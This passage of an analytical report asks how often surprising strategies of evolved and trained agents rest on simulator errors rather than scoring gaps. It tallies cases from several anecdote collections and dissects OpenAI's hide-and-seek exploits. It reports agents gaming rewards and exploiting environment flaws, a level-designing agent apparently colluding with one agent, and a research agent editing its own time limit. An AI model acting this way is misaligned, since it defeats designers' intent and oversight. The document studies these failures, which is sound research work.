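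Lehman and colleagues describe a fault that the published paper doesn't mention. To save computing time, the simulator estimated the longest time step each body could tolerate. It gave shorter steps to bodies with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which received a long step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. When the physics engine pushed those cells out, it added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

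In Sims's published simulator, larger errors led to a shorter time step. In the soft-robot simulator, the time step depended on the number of cells, regardless of the actual error. A mutation that removed cells could therefore make the physics less accurate and the robot faster.

The team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the calculation of the time step to reduce penetration. The account describes these changes as one patch, so it's unclear which of them was necessary. The size limit only bans the bodies that had exposed the fault and doesn't correct the physics.

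The gaits in the published paper are more lifelike. Some robots arched and stretched like inchworms, using opposing groups of muscle, and some galloped on long legs stiffened with the bone-like material. Another common gait, the Jitter, moved the robot forward by bouncing its rear section up and down. A muscle that changes its volume by 20% can drive this bounce without any free energy, though on video it might look much like the old exploit. Rerunning the Jitter with a much shorter time step would show whether errors in the simulated ground contact contributed to it.

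Cheney and colleagues also challenged several scientists to design a fast robot by hand from the same materials. None beat the evolved robots, though the sample was too small for formal results. If the simulator was accurate by then, this suggests that people have weak intuitions about how soft bodies move, which favours the rival explanation of surprise. Any remaining faults would have given evolution an unfair advantage, because the human designers were presumably relying on ordinary physics.

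### An aircraft brake and a video game

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to bring the aircraft to a smooth stop. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, although Feldt had expected the search to take many generations.

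Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator miscalculated the force when the hook attached to the cable. A force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, just as a 16-bit counter returns to zero when one is added to its highest value, 65,535. A controller that braked violently enough could therefore get a perfect score for putting no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. The false zero presumably affected the stress score more than it affected the braking, since an aircraft with no force acting on it would have run off the deck.

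Sims's swimmers could evolve to gain gradually more energy from simulator errors, but an overflow gives no benefit until the force exceeds the limit. Evolution still found the overflow quickly, probably because a controller can brake too hard without fine adjustment.

Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, but Feldt kept working on the problem. Feldt (1998) evolved 80 controllers and ran them on 10,000 test cases. Another 1998 paper by Feldt, *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, analysed 435 controllers. Feldt wanted programs that fail in different situations, so that the majority can mask the faults of a few. Feldt had probably corrected the overflow by then. If so, the failures in these tests suggest that the task had become difficult again.

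The video game NERO, released in 2005, offers a clearer comparison of behavior before and after a bug fix. Players train simulated robots that evolve during the game, and can put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the vertical walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

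The team corrected a fault, the search continued, and the designers got the behaviour they had originally expected, as the simulator-error account predicts. However, walking around a wall is an obvious solution. Sims's corrected simulator left much more room for unexpected solutions because it did not fix the creatures' bodies in advance.

### A bug that made the task harder

In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control OSCAR-6, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that the change had disabled its main motor, so it could no longer turn directly towards distant targets.

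The arm reached them anyway. It turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia turned the whole robot slightly. It repeated this until it reached the target. A person on a swivel chair can turn similarly by swinging their arms slowly to one side and jerking them back. The trick depends on friction in the bearing, which holds the chair still during the slow movement but not during the jerk. Without friction, the two movements would cancel out. If OSCAR-6's simulator modelled friction reasonably well, a real arm with a dead motor could do the same.

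The strategy worked around a real simulator error rather than exploiting it. Twitching stops working once an energy leak is repaired, but repairing the motor would only make the swinging unnecessary. In this report's terms, the arm found a valid surprise under conditions that the researchers had created by mistake. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless place it under "unintended debugging", their category for exploited bugs, even though the bug was an obstacle in this case.

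They also describe a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled on purpose, expecting the arm to push a small box around clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers open and became wedged between them. As with the accidental restriction, the designers had underestimated what the remaining parts could do.

### From case reports to frequencies

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a mechanism exists. Sims's swimmers and the soft robots show that evolution can exploit free energy from numerical error, and the falling towers show that it can exploit gaps in the scoring even when the physics is sound. The evidence for the cause is stronger in some cases than in others. The accounts explain step by step how the soft robots got their free push, but identify the fault in NERO only as an engine bug. None of them describes a full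 test of whether repairing the fault removes the strategy.

We can't tell from the reports how common each mechanism is, because they leave out the runs in which nothing remarkable happened. Sims ran many separate evolutions and inspected the most successful creatures from each, but didn't publish the share that had exploited a fault. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and selected the best, which favours stories that are striking and easy to explain.

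Other biases work in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. *Unshackling Evolution* fits this pattern, since it doesn't mention the vibrating robots, and other teams may have fixed similar faults without reporting them. Small errors are also hard to notice. Anyone watching will question a creature that shoots into the air after bumping its own corners together, but they can't easily tell when a tenth of a swimmer's speed comes from errors in the integrator.

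## How many published surprises rest on simulator errors

The frequency version of the claim is about proportions, so we can test it by counting. Three collections are large enough to be worth counting. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes about digital evolution from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues wrote a sequel in 2026, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the sequel, maintains the third collection, a public spreadsheet of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose.

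The spreadsheet held 30 examples in April 2018 and, according to Krakovna and colleagues, around 60 in 2020. The counts below use a copy published as *Specification Gaming Examples*, which has 62 rows, the newest from 2021. Krakovna mentions over 70 examples in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. If the list has since gained ten more examples, and all ten rest on faulty physics, physics errors would rise from 18% to 29% of the total.

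### The editors' own categories

Lehman and colleagues group their anecdotes under 27 titles, some of which cover several stories. Five titles concern misspecified fitness functions, six concern exploited bugs, eight describe results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, and eight describe convergence with biology. If we take the titles at face value, bugs account for six of the 27 (22%), while 16 describe results that weren't failures.

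The sequel's headings are harder to use. Dharna and colleagues list four anecdotes about superhuman play, six about exploited rewards, six about exploited environments, six about foundation models (large models trained on very broad data, such as those behind chatbots) and four about science. These headings mix causes with fields of application, so an anecdote about an exploited reward can appear under exploited rewards or foundation models.

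Dharna and colleagues give a criterion for separating the two clusters about exploits. In one, the reward is flawed, and the agent does something that the scoring rules accept but the designers didn't want. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment doesn't constrain the agent enough, and the agent gets around the challenge through a glitch or an omission. Designers usually fix the first by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

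Two of the editors' cases show how fuzzy the line is between simulator errors and flawed rewards. In early versions of hide-and-seek, the hiders ran away forever across an endless plain. The designers added both walls and a penalty for leaving the play area, and the editors concede that the case could have gone under either heading. In a StarCraft II experiment, agents left the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The designers changed the boundary. If they had penalised the agents instead, the editors would have filed the same behaviour under flawed rewards. Because the classification depends on which repair was convenient, we can't learn much about causes from it.

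A rough count is still possible. Besides the six anecdotes under exploited environments, at least three others involve a gap in the environment: a glitch in Minecraft, a fusion reactor whose controller could use coils that the engineers would not have used, and a research agent that could edit its own time limit. Of these nine or more, only hide-and-seek involves a flaw in a physics engine. If we include learned simulators, there is a second case, in which an agent exploited a neural network's imitation of the game Doom.

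### One rule for all three collections

To compare the collections, we apply the same rule to each. The table below uses the five sources of surprise, with simulator errors split in two. We count each title, anecdote or row once, keeping the editors' divisions, and assign it to the source whose repair would probably have stopped the strategy. We can only say "probably" because the descriptions hardly ever report a proper repair test. When an entry tells several stories, or a simulator fault is one plausible reading, we attribute it to the simulator. The counts in the first two rows therefore lean in favor of the frequency version.

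| Main source | Lehman and colleagues | Dharna and colleagues | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator error in the physics | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Simulator error elsewhere (game rules, sensors, learned simulators) | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Modelling omission | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unforeseen permitted move | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Scoring gap | 4 | 11 | 29 |
| Valid surprise | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| No strategy to classify | 4 | 1 | 0 |
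| Total | 27 | 26 | 62 |

Errors in simulated physics explain 15% of the surprises in the first collection, 4% in the second and 18% in the third. With other simulator errors added, the shares are 19%, 15% and 35%, all well below half.

A defender of the claim could object that valid surprises don't belong in the denominator, since nobody blamed simulator bugs for moves like AlphaGo's. If we drop the valid surprises and the entries without a strategy, simulator errors of both kinds make up five of 11, four of 18 and 22 of 60. The first share is 45%, close to half, but it rests on only 11 entries and on a tie-breaking rule that favours the claim.

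The 2018 editors judged that scoring gaps are probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. In the table, the largest group in their own collection is valid surprises, but this doesn't refute their judgement, because they picked stories for variety and interest. The other two collections are consistent with it, since scoring gaps are the largest group in both, at 42% of the sequel and 47% of the spreadsheet, although neither is restricted to evolution.

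### Entries that are hard to place

Some of these numbers would change if another reader coded the entries. The most awkward entry to code in the 2018 collection combines three stories. In the first, an evolutionary search for optical systems beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. In the second, William Punch and a group of physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the program placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, and the next result broke another physical law. In the third, Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of the ground from the echoes of explosions. The search produced chaotic piles of rock that scored very well on a standard criterion from geology, but an expert dismissed them at once.

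The lens and the rocks are scoring gaps, because the specification left out something any expert would have taken for granted. The carbon atom strategy relied on a flaw in a physics model, and under the tie-breaking rule the whole entry counts as a physics error. Splitting every entry into separate strategies would add physics errors, but it would add scoring gaps faster, because the entries on fitness functions contain the most stories.

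In another entry, neural networks had to learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. The experimenters always presented food and poison in alternation, and networks evolved that ignored most of their sensory input and switched between eating and not eating. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order, so judged by that fix, the fault was in the environment. The table lists the case as a scoring gap because the score measured correct choices, while the researchers wanted learning. Under either classification, the simulator computed what it was supposed to.

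The two sets of editors also classify nearly the same trick differently. In the 2018 collection, a six-legged robot that had to walk without putting its feet down turned over and walked on its elbows, which the editors list as an unexpected but valid solution. In the sequel, a simulated humanoid dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips, which the editors list under environmental weaknesses. Shortly afterwards, Dharna and colleagues mention it as an agent exploiting bugs in a physics engine, but their account of the experiment describes no bug. The team that ran it had deliberately removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell, to see which gaits would turn up. Both robot teams wanted as many different gaits as possible, so the table treats both results as valid surprises.

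In the Minecraft case, the agent made an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward code treated the item as real. Fixing either the game or the reward code would have prevented this. The table lists the case as a game error, a choice that again favours the claim.

Five entries surprised the researchers but involved neither a simulator error nor a clever way to score. In one, a simulated swimmer evolved by Peter Krčah carried a small fin that did nothing. Mutations in that system could shrink a body part but never delete it, and the fin was the remnant of a large block that had got in the way. In another, early evolved computer programs filled up with junk code, which protected their offspring because mutations that landed in it did no harm.

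The valid surprises are numerous and varied, and include Go strategies, poker strategies and furniture. Professional designers had told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. His system evolved several, and people have used one of them for nearly two decades. Some of these cases arguably impressed outsiders more than they surprised the experimenters. Excluding a few of them from the count would slightly raise the share of simulator errors.

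### The columns overlap

The three columns shouldn't be added into one figure for 115 cases, because the collections share too many stories. Fourteen of the spreadsheet's rows are credited to Lehman and colleagues, including six of its 11 physics errors. Only five of the remaining 48 rows, or about 10%, rest on faulty physics. Another six rows describe cases that also appear in the sequel.

The editors also divide the same evidence differently. The 2018 collection puts Sims's twitching swimmers, his jumpers and the vibrating soft robots under one title, while the spreadsheet gives each its own row. The three exploits therefore count once in the first column and three times in the third, and such choices could account for much of the difference between 15% and 18%.

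### Counting only simulated bodies

A fairer test of the frequency version than the full table counts only the anecdotes that use a physics engine, because an agent that plays Go or writes text can't exploit one. The sequel has only one physics error partly because only four of its anecdotes put robots or figures in a physics engine. The field had moved on to language models and games, so the fall from four physics errors in 2018 to one in 2026 isn't evidence of better simulators.

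About two dozen rows of the spreadsheet depend on how simulated robots, creatures, vehicles or atoms move. Physics errors explain about ten of them, and gaps in the scoring explain about another ten. In one of the scoring cases, a bicycle circled its goal because the reward didn't penalise riding away from it. In another, a robot threw a pancake as high as it could because its reward grew with the time the pancake stayed off the ground. The few remaining cases include a faulty contact sensor and an arm that moved the table instead of the block on top of it.

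The claim about frequency is nearly true for simulated creatures, where broken physics explains about half of the surprises and is about as common a cause as a badly chosen score. People who know these stories mainly from videos of such creatures would be mistaken to assume that simulator errors are as common a cause of unexpected behaviour in general.

### What the collections leave out

All these figures describe published stories, and the process that selects them has several biases.

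The first bias is a preference for entertainment. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and the spreadsheet entry on a simulated cheetah that exploited an overflow error lists "visual hilarity" among the results. This bias probably favours simulator errors, because faulty physics often looks absurd on video. A slightly wrong reward may produce a robot that walks with a limp, which people are less likely to submit to a collection.

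The sequel's editors selected anecdotes differently. Their call for anecdotes asked for any surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave hacked reward functions and loopholes in environments as examples. They also approached researchers who had already told them a suitable story, and left out most staged tests of whether a model would deceive or blackmail someone. A call worded this way will attract stories about gaps in scoring and moves the rules permitted, and may discourage people from sending in a harmless numerical glitch.

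The table could instead understate simulator errors, if they go unpublished more often than other surprises do. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to treat surprises as obstacles, so they fix the bug, refocus the experiment and move on. Many also consider surprise too subjective for a scientific paper, and the surprising behaviour is often unrelated to the question they set out to study.

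We can work out how strong this effect would have to be. Let *s* be the share of simulator errors among published surprises, and suppose that a surprise with any other cause is *r* times as likely to be published. The true share is then

*t* = *r* · *s* / (*r* · *s* + 1 − *s*)

which reaches one half when *r* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. For the 22 simulator errors in the spreadsheet, this gives *r* = 40/22, or about 1.8. For its 11 physics errors alone, *r* is 4.6. For both kinds of simulator error together, the 2018 collection requires 4.4 and the sequel 5.5.

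A factor of 1.8 is easy to believe, so the spreadsheet can't rule out that simulator errors in the broad sense, including bugs in video games, cause half of all specification gaming. A factor of four or five is harder to accept, because researchers also hide surprises that have other causes. For example, a team published a method in 2020 in which one agent designs training levels for two others. When they applied it to robot control, the designing agent appeared to collude with one of those two agents against the other. The reward caused this behavior, but it went unreported for six years, until the sequel.

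The sequel offers a weak check on this. If the usual publication habits had kept many physics errors hidden, a call for untold stories should have revealed some. Sixteen of the sequel's 26 anecdotes are newly documented, although some add detail to experiments that were already public, and none of the 16 rests on a fault in a physics engine. The check is weak because the editors chose what to print and few of the contributors were working with simulated bodies.

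The 90 submissions for the 2018 collection set another limit on the share of surprises caused by simulator errors. Counted by project, six of the printed anecdotes involve such errors. Assuming one anecdote per submission, 58 were not printed. Simulator errors would account for a majority of all 90 only if they had caused at least 40 of those 58, or 69%. The editors would then have had to reject such stories far more often than others, even though they had a category for them.

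The spreadsheet also has a bias built into its definition. It collects gaming, and Krakovna checks that submitted behaviour is a hack and not merely surprising, so valid surprises are excluded on purpose. The only two in the table are the robot arm with the disabled gripper and an evolved circuit that relied on quirks of its chip, which got in because the line is hard to draw. Leaving out valid surprises exaggerates the share of every kind of failure, including simulator errors. The 2018 collection has 12 valid surprises for every 11 failures. Adding valid surprises to the spreadsheet in that proportion would lower the share of simulator errors from 35% to about 18%.

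### A survey that nobody seems to have run

Dharna and colleagues gathered stories of surprises again and opened a public repository for more, but even a better collection won't show how common such cases are, because it would still leave out the projects in which everything went as planned. The survey that Lehman and colleagues proposed could include those projects, but eight years later nobody appears to have carried it out.

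A useful survey would start from a random sample of projects instead of a call for stories. Before the first run, researchers would write down what they expected, to guard against hindsight bias. They would then log every departure from that expectation, including bugs they fixed the same day, and record which repair stopped the behaviour. A random sample of 100 surprises would give the share of simulator errors to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish 20% from 50%. The number of surprises per project would also help test the reduction version, provided that some of the projects used physical machines.

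Even a short questionnaire would help if it asked researchers for their most recent surprise instead of their best one. This would remove much of the bias towards entertaining stories, though the answers would still depend on memory and self-report.

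## OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

The published collections mostly describe surprising strategies one at a time, after the designers had patched them. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment allows a closer comparison, because one team trained agents in several versions of the same environment and reported some of what it had expected. The agents found at least five strategies that surprised the team, and these had different causes.

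### The game

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes agents playing in a square arena simulated with MuJoCo. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and immovable walls and rooms in random places. Games lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

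After the preparation phase, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team earned anything for touching a box or a ramp. The only other incentive was a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the play area, which was 18 metres across.

An agent could move, grab and lock at the same time. It moved by applying a force to itself along the floor and turned by applying a torque. Grabbing bound the agent to the closest object for as long as it kept the action on. Locking fixed an object in place, and only the agent's own team could unlock it. Agents could grab or lock only nearby objects in front of them.

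The agents learned through self-play, all using copies of one neural network. The team trained them three times from different random starting points and published both the average and the individual runs. The six stages also appeared when each agent had its own network, but training then took more games.

### Six stages

At first, the hiders just ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag ramps to the forts and jump in. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to stop this by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking them there.

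The researchers believed this fourth stage would be the last. None of the first four had surprised them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. No new stage appeared for about 270 million games.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to surf on boxes. The boxes were too high to climb directly, so a seeker dragged one to a ramp that the hiders had locked, climbed the ramp and moved onto the box. The seeker then rode the box to the hiders' fort and jumped inside. Bowen Baker, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the team was "definitely surprised".

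In response, the hiders learned after 458 million games to lock every box before building a fort. This only partly worked. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking all the boxes, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

A team that stopped training after 200 million games would have reported four stages, all roughly as expected. The number of surprises found in an environment therefore depends on how long the search runs, even when the flaw that allows them has been there since the first game.

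### The mechanics of box surfing

Because the move action works even off the ground, a seeker that grabs the box beneath it and then moves drags the box along.

Let the seeker have mass *m* and the box mass *M*. The move action applies a force *F* to the seeker, the floor resists the sliding box with friction *f*, and the grip passes a force *G* from the seeker to the box and an equal and opposite one back. If the two move together with acceleration *a*, then

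*m* · *a* = *F* − *G*

*M* · *a* = *G* − *f*

Adding these equations eliminates *G*:

(*m* + *M*) · *a* = *F* − *f*

The pair speeds up whenever *F* is larger than *f*. If, for illustration, each had a mass of 50 kilograms, *F* were 300 newtons and *f* were 100 newtons, the pair would accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Starting from rest, they would cover 9 metres, half the width of the arena, in three seconds.

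A real rider has to get *F* from somewhere. If the box is the only thing within reach, pushing oneself forward with a force *F* means pushing the box backward with the same force. The second equation becomes *M* · *a* = *G* − *F* − *f*, and the sum is now

(*m* + *M*) · *a* = −*f*

The rider's push cancels out, so friction slows a sliding box and a box at rest stays at rest. A person could still shuffle a box along by jerking their weight back and forth, because the floor can then push harder in one direction than the other. This doesn't explain surfing, because it requires moving relative to the box, and a seeker can surf while bound firmly to it.

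The same action is a reasonable simplification of walking on the ground. A walking animal pushes the ground backward, and the ground pushes the animal forward. The designers kept only the forward push, without the legs or their grip on the floor, and didn't require the agent to have anything to push against. This would hardly matter for a drone, because it can push against the air. A powerful enough drone, unlike a walking machine, really could drag along a box that it was sitting on.

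### Whose error was it?

When Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation, they add "in MuJoCo" in square brackets, and they call surfing a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI had encouraged this reading by announcing on Twitter that the agents ended up using tools to "break our simulated physics" (reproduced in The Sociable).

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* attributes surfing to the action rule, and this is a better explanation than simulator error. The designers had MuJoCo apply a force to the seeker, and the engine computed the motion that force would cause. A shorter time step would make the calculation more accurate, but the seeker would still surf. The grip is also separate from the engine's physics. In the notes to its released code, OpenAI describes grabbing and locking as game mechanics that belong in wrappers, the layers of code around the simulation.

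In this report's terms, surfing exploits a modelling omission, because the simulator doesn't require agents to have something to push against when they move. This made possible a move that the rules permitted but the designers had not foreseen. Surfing would count as a simulator error if the team had meant the force to work only on the ground and had forgotten to program the check, but nothing in the team's account of the action suggests this.

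The distinction matters because the deflationary claim covers both the physical world and robust software. A seeker couldn't surf in a real arena, but it still could in a program with no coding or numerical errors, because the program would carry out the designers' action rule exactly.

### Ramps through walls and into the air

OpenAI also reported exploits that were not among the six stages. Packt Hub summarises two that involved ramps.

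In one of them, the hiders removed the ramps from the play area. Dharna and colleagues explain that a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, until it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This is a contact error, since the designers relied on the engine to keep the wall solid. That is why the count of published surprises lists the hide-and-seek anecdote under errors in the physics.

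The engine probably let the ramp overlap the wall slightly and then tried to push it out. In a corner, the engine has to push the ramp away from two walls at once, and these corrections can conflict. Once most of the ramp has passed the middle of a thin wall, the shortest way out may be on the far side. OpenAI didn't publish enough detail to confirm this.

Pushing a ramp through a wall was better for the hiders than locking it, since a seeker can still use a locked ramp to climb onto a box. The team also built a simpler version of the game, called the quadrant environment, with a single room in one corner and one ramp that nobody could lock. There the hiders dragged the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes. Fixing the contact physics would have stopped the hiders from pushing ramps through walls, but they could still have locked the ramps or hidden them indoors.

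In the other exploit, the seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The cause is less certain here, because real skateboarders also use ramps to get into the air. An agent that reaches the ramp at speed *v* and coasts can rise by at most *v*²/2*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This limit is about 0.46 metres at 3 metres per second and 1.3 metres at 5 metres per second. The move action can increase the height by pushing the agent as it climbs.

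If a seeker launched higher than both contributions together allow, the contact between agent, ramp and wall would have to have created energy, which can happen when simulated bodies overlap. This is plausible because the launch needs a wall and a particular angle. However, OpenAI's summary attributes only the hiders' trick to contact physics, and it gives no speeds or heights for the seekers' launches. A contact error is the likely cause of those launches, but this is unproven.

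### Running away forever

The hiders that ran away across an endless plain could do so because it had no boundary, not because of an error in the physics. Running for the whole game and carrying a shield are both physically possible.

Accounts of this strategy differ. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders that grabbed a wall, ran backward behind it and always won. In Packt Hub's summary, the hiders took a box, and learned to do so only in rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Both could be right if the hiders learned the strategy in only a few training runs but always won with it in those runs.

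More accurate contact physics would not have prevented this strategy. A fence around a physical arena would, but a robot in an open field could use the same strategy until its battery ran out.

### Trapping the seekers

The clearest surprise without a physics error came from a variant the team called the food protection game. Fifty food pellets were scattered over the central part of a walled arena, which also held seven long boxes. Two seekers earned points by collecting the pellets, and three hiders lost the same number of points. Only the hiders could move during the first 100 of the 200 time steps, and only the seekers during the last 60.

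The hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. They learned to use two boxes to make the trap secure. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, out of their way, and then quickly fetched a box. The team had hoped that the hiders would instead build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

The researchers wrote that this behaviour was "completely surprising to us", which is stronger than anything they wrote about surfing. It depended on ordinary pushing and on boxes that stayed where the hiders put them. The rules had disabled the seekers' actions, but the hiders could still push them, just as people can push a switched-off robot.

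The trap is a permitted move that the designers didn't foresee, or a valid surprise if we take the goal to be protecting the food. The designers had also wanted large, complex forts, and the result fell short of that. They could have prevented the trap by anchoring the seekers to the floor during the preparation phase, but they don't report trying this.

OpenAI's researchers varied a penalty that discouraged the hiders from going too close to the walls. The hiders' main strategy stayed the same in each version, but its details changed. In the main version, the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, and the trap appeared after about 70 billion samples of experience. Without the penalty, the trap took half as long to appear, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the centre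 and used a long box to push the seekers away.

In another variant, the hiders could eat food while they were out of sight, and they learned to build their forts around it, as the team had intended. In a further variant, each pellet disappeared when a hider ate it, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central zone. The hiders learned to enclose the whole zone when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

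### How randomness changed the number of stages

The team also tested how much of the progression depended on variety in the training environment. It removed, step by step, the randomness in the number of agents, the boxes, the starting positions and the walls, while keeping the amount of data in each network update the same.

| Agents per team | Number of boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages that appeared |
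|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

The team reports no change to the action rule in these tests, so the flaw that allowed surfing was presumably present in all seven versions. The seekers exploited it in only three, all with random walls. In two of the versions without walls, a lone hider learned to run away behind a box. This looks like a milder form of the endless running, and it left the seekers with no fort to break into.

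Surfing became worthwhile only after the hiders had built forts and locked the ramps. The seeker also had to fetch a box, take it to a ramp, climb up, grab the box from above and ride it to the fort, and most of these steps earned no reward on their own. Sims's twitching swimmers could find their exploit more easily, since every slightly faster twitch made them swim faster. A simulator flaw can therefore go unused for hundreds of millions of games if exploiting it takes many steps and the opponents still allow simpler strategies.

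These results favour the explanation that surprise comes from the size of the search space, because more varied environments produced more stages, including the two that surprised the team. But surfing, at least, also required the flaw, so both explanations apply here. The table gives only one result per version and omits how long each run lasted, so some of the simpler versions might have reached further stages with more training.

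The amount of computing power mattered as well. In the team's test of scale, training with the default settings took 34 hours and 132.3 million games to reach ramp defence. With batches a quarter or an eighth as large, it never reached that stage. A team with less computing power could have used the same flawed environment and never seen the agents surf.

### What would survive outside the simulator

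Of the five surprising strategies, one clearly depended on an error in the physics engine, and the launches off ramps probably did too. Surfing depended on the action rule, the endless running on a missing boundary, and the trap on none of these. At most two of the five therefore support the frequency version of the claim, or three if surfing counts as a simulator error, as Dharna and colleagues classify it. Five strategies that OpenAI chose to report are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the result can depend heavily on one disputed classification.

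The reduction version is stronger when the simulator is compared with a physical arena than with faultless software. A physical arena would prevent surfing and stop ramps from passing through walls. Faultless software would still allow surfing, but it would stop ramps from passing through walls and perhaps prevent the launches. The trap would work in both settings, as would running away if nobody had set a boundary.

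The agents learned another surprising strategy, box surfing, even after the designers had added a boundary to repair one flaw. This is weak evidence against the reduction version, because surfing relied on a different flaw that the designers had not repaired. The food protection game is better evidence, since its main surprise would probably have remained without either flaw.

A physical version of hide-and-seek might still produce fewer surprises because robots play slowly. At one minute per game, a single arena would need about 48 years to reach the first forts and more than 700 to reach surfing. If robots learned from scratch and surprised nobody in their first 10,000 games, we would learn little about the physical world, because the simulated agents had not built a fort by then either.

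For the difference version, the hiders' treatment of the ramps suggests that agents who lose one exploit may reach the same goal by ordinary means. The trap suggests that surprising strategies in a more realistic environment would rely less on impossible motion and more on overlooked readings of the rules. Both are inferences, because the team never trained agents on the same game with and without its flaws.

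The researchers thought the strategy space was limited and that agents would probably not get beyond six stages in the existing environment. They had previously expected four.

### Replications and the missing repair

The direct test would be to correct the force rule and train again. The original team reports no such run, and a search for replications found none either.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, came closest to the original conditions. They tested a faster reinforcement learning system with the same environment settings, network and training parameters. But they describe only four stages, and they measured how quickly the agents learned to lock the ramps. They also doubled the size of the playground, which nearly doubled the training time with the same computing resources. Neither experiment shows whether surfing would have appeared later.

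Other studies changed the game in ways that made surfing unlikely or pointless. *AutoDIME* (2022) and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used the quadrant environment, and each reported four stages. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), Kamal, Niazi and Afzal let the agents fly, and left out the ramps because they expected the agents to fly over walls. They also rewarded hiders directly for closing doors and windows, so it is not surprising that the hiders learned to do so.

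The most recent attempt, *AgentGarten* (2026), used pretrained agents with general knowledge of objects and tools. They saw the arena through generated images, acted by writing short programs, and kept notes between rounds of five games. The hiders were building shelters by round 4, and the seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10. That was after about 50 games, compared with 100 million in the original experiment. The report does not mention surfing. Agents that start with human ideas about ramps may also start with strategies humans expect, and 50 games give them little time to find others.

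Outsiders have not found it easy to reproduce the original training. In May 2024, a user asked on the code's public Issues page whether anyone could do it. OpenAI labels the code an archive and expects no updates.

To prevent surfing, the program should push whatever is under an agent backward with the same force that pushes the agent forward. A fixed floor would absorb this push, so ordinary movement would stay the same. On a loose box, the two forces would cancel, and the seeker could no longer surf. Switching off the force in mid-air wouldn't be enough, because a seeker standing on a box isn't in mid-air.

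The correction might also weaken the ordinary strategy of using a ramp to enter a fort. Under the original rule, a seeker that jumps from a ramp can keep pushing itself forward in the air, which may help it clear the wall. Researchers would therefore have to check that seekers could still get in this way. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether surfing had disappeared because the correction prevented it or because the hiders no longer needed to lock up the ramps.

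A large laboratory could probably supply the computing power needed. At the original team's speed, 380 million games would take about four days. Mei and colleagues reached ramp defence up to five times faster, which suggests that their system could get as far in less than a day. The run would need to continue well beyond that point to give the seekers time to find another way in.

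## What happens when a simulator is corrected or replaced

Outside hide-and-seek, several teams have repaired an environment and then searched again. Some got the behaviour they wanted. Others got a new exploit.

### Patches and what followed them

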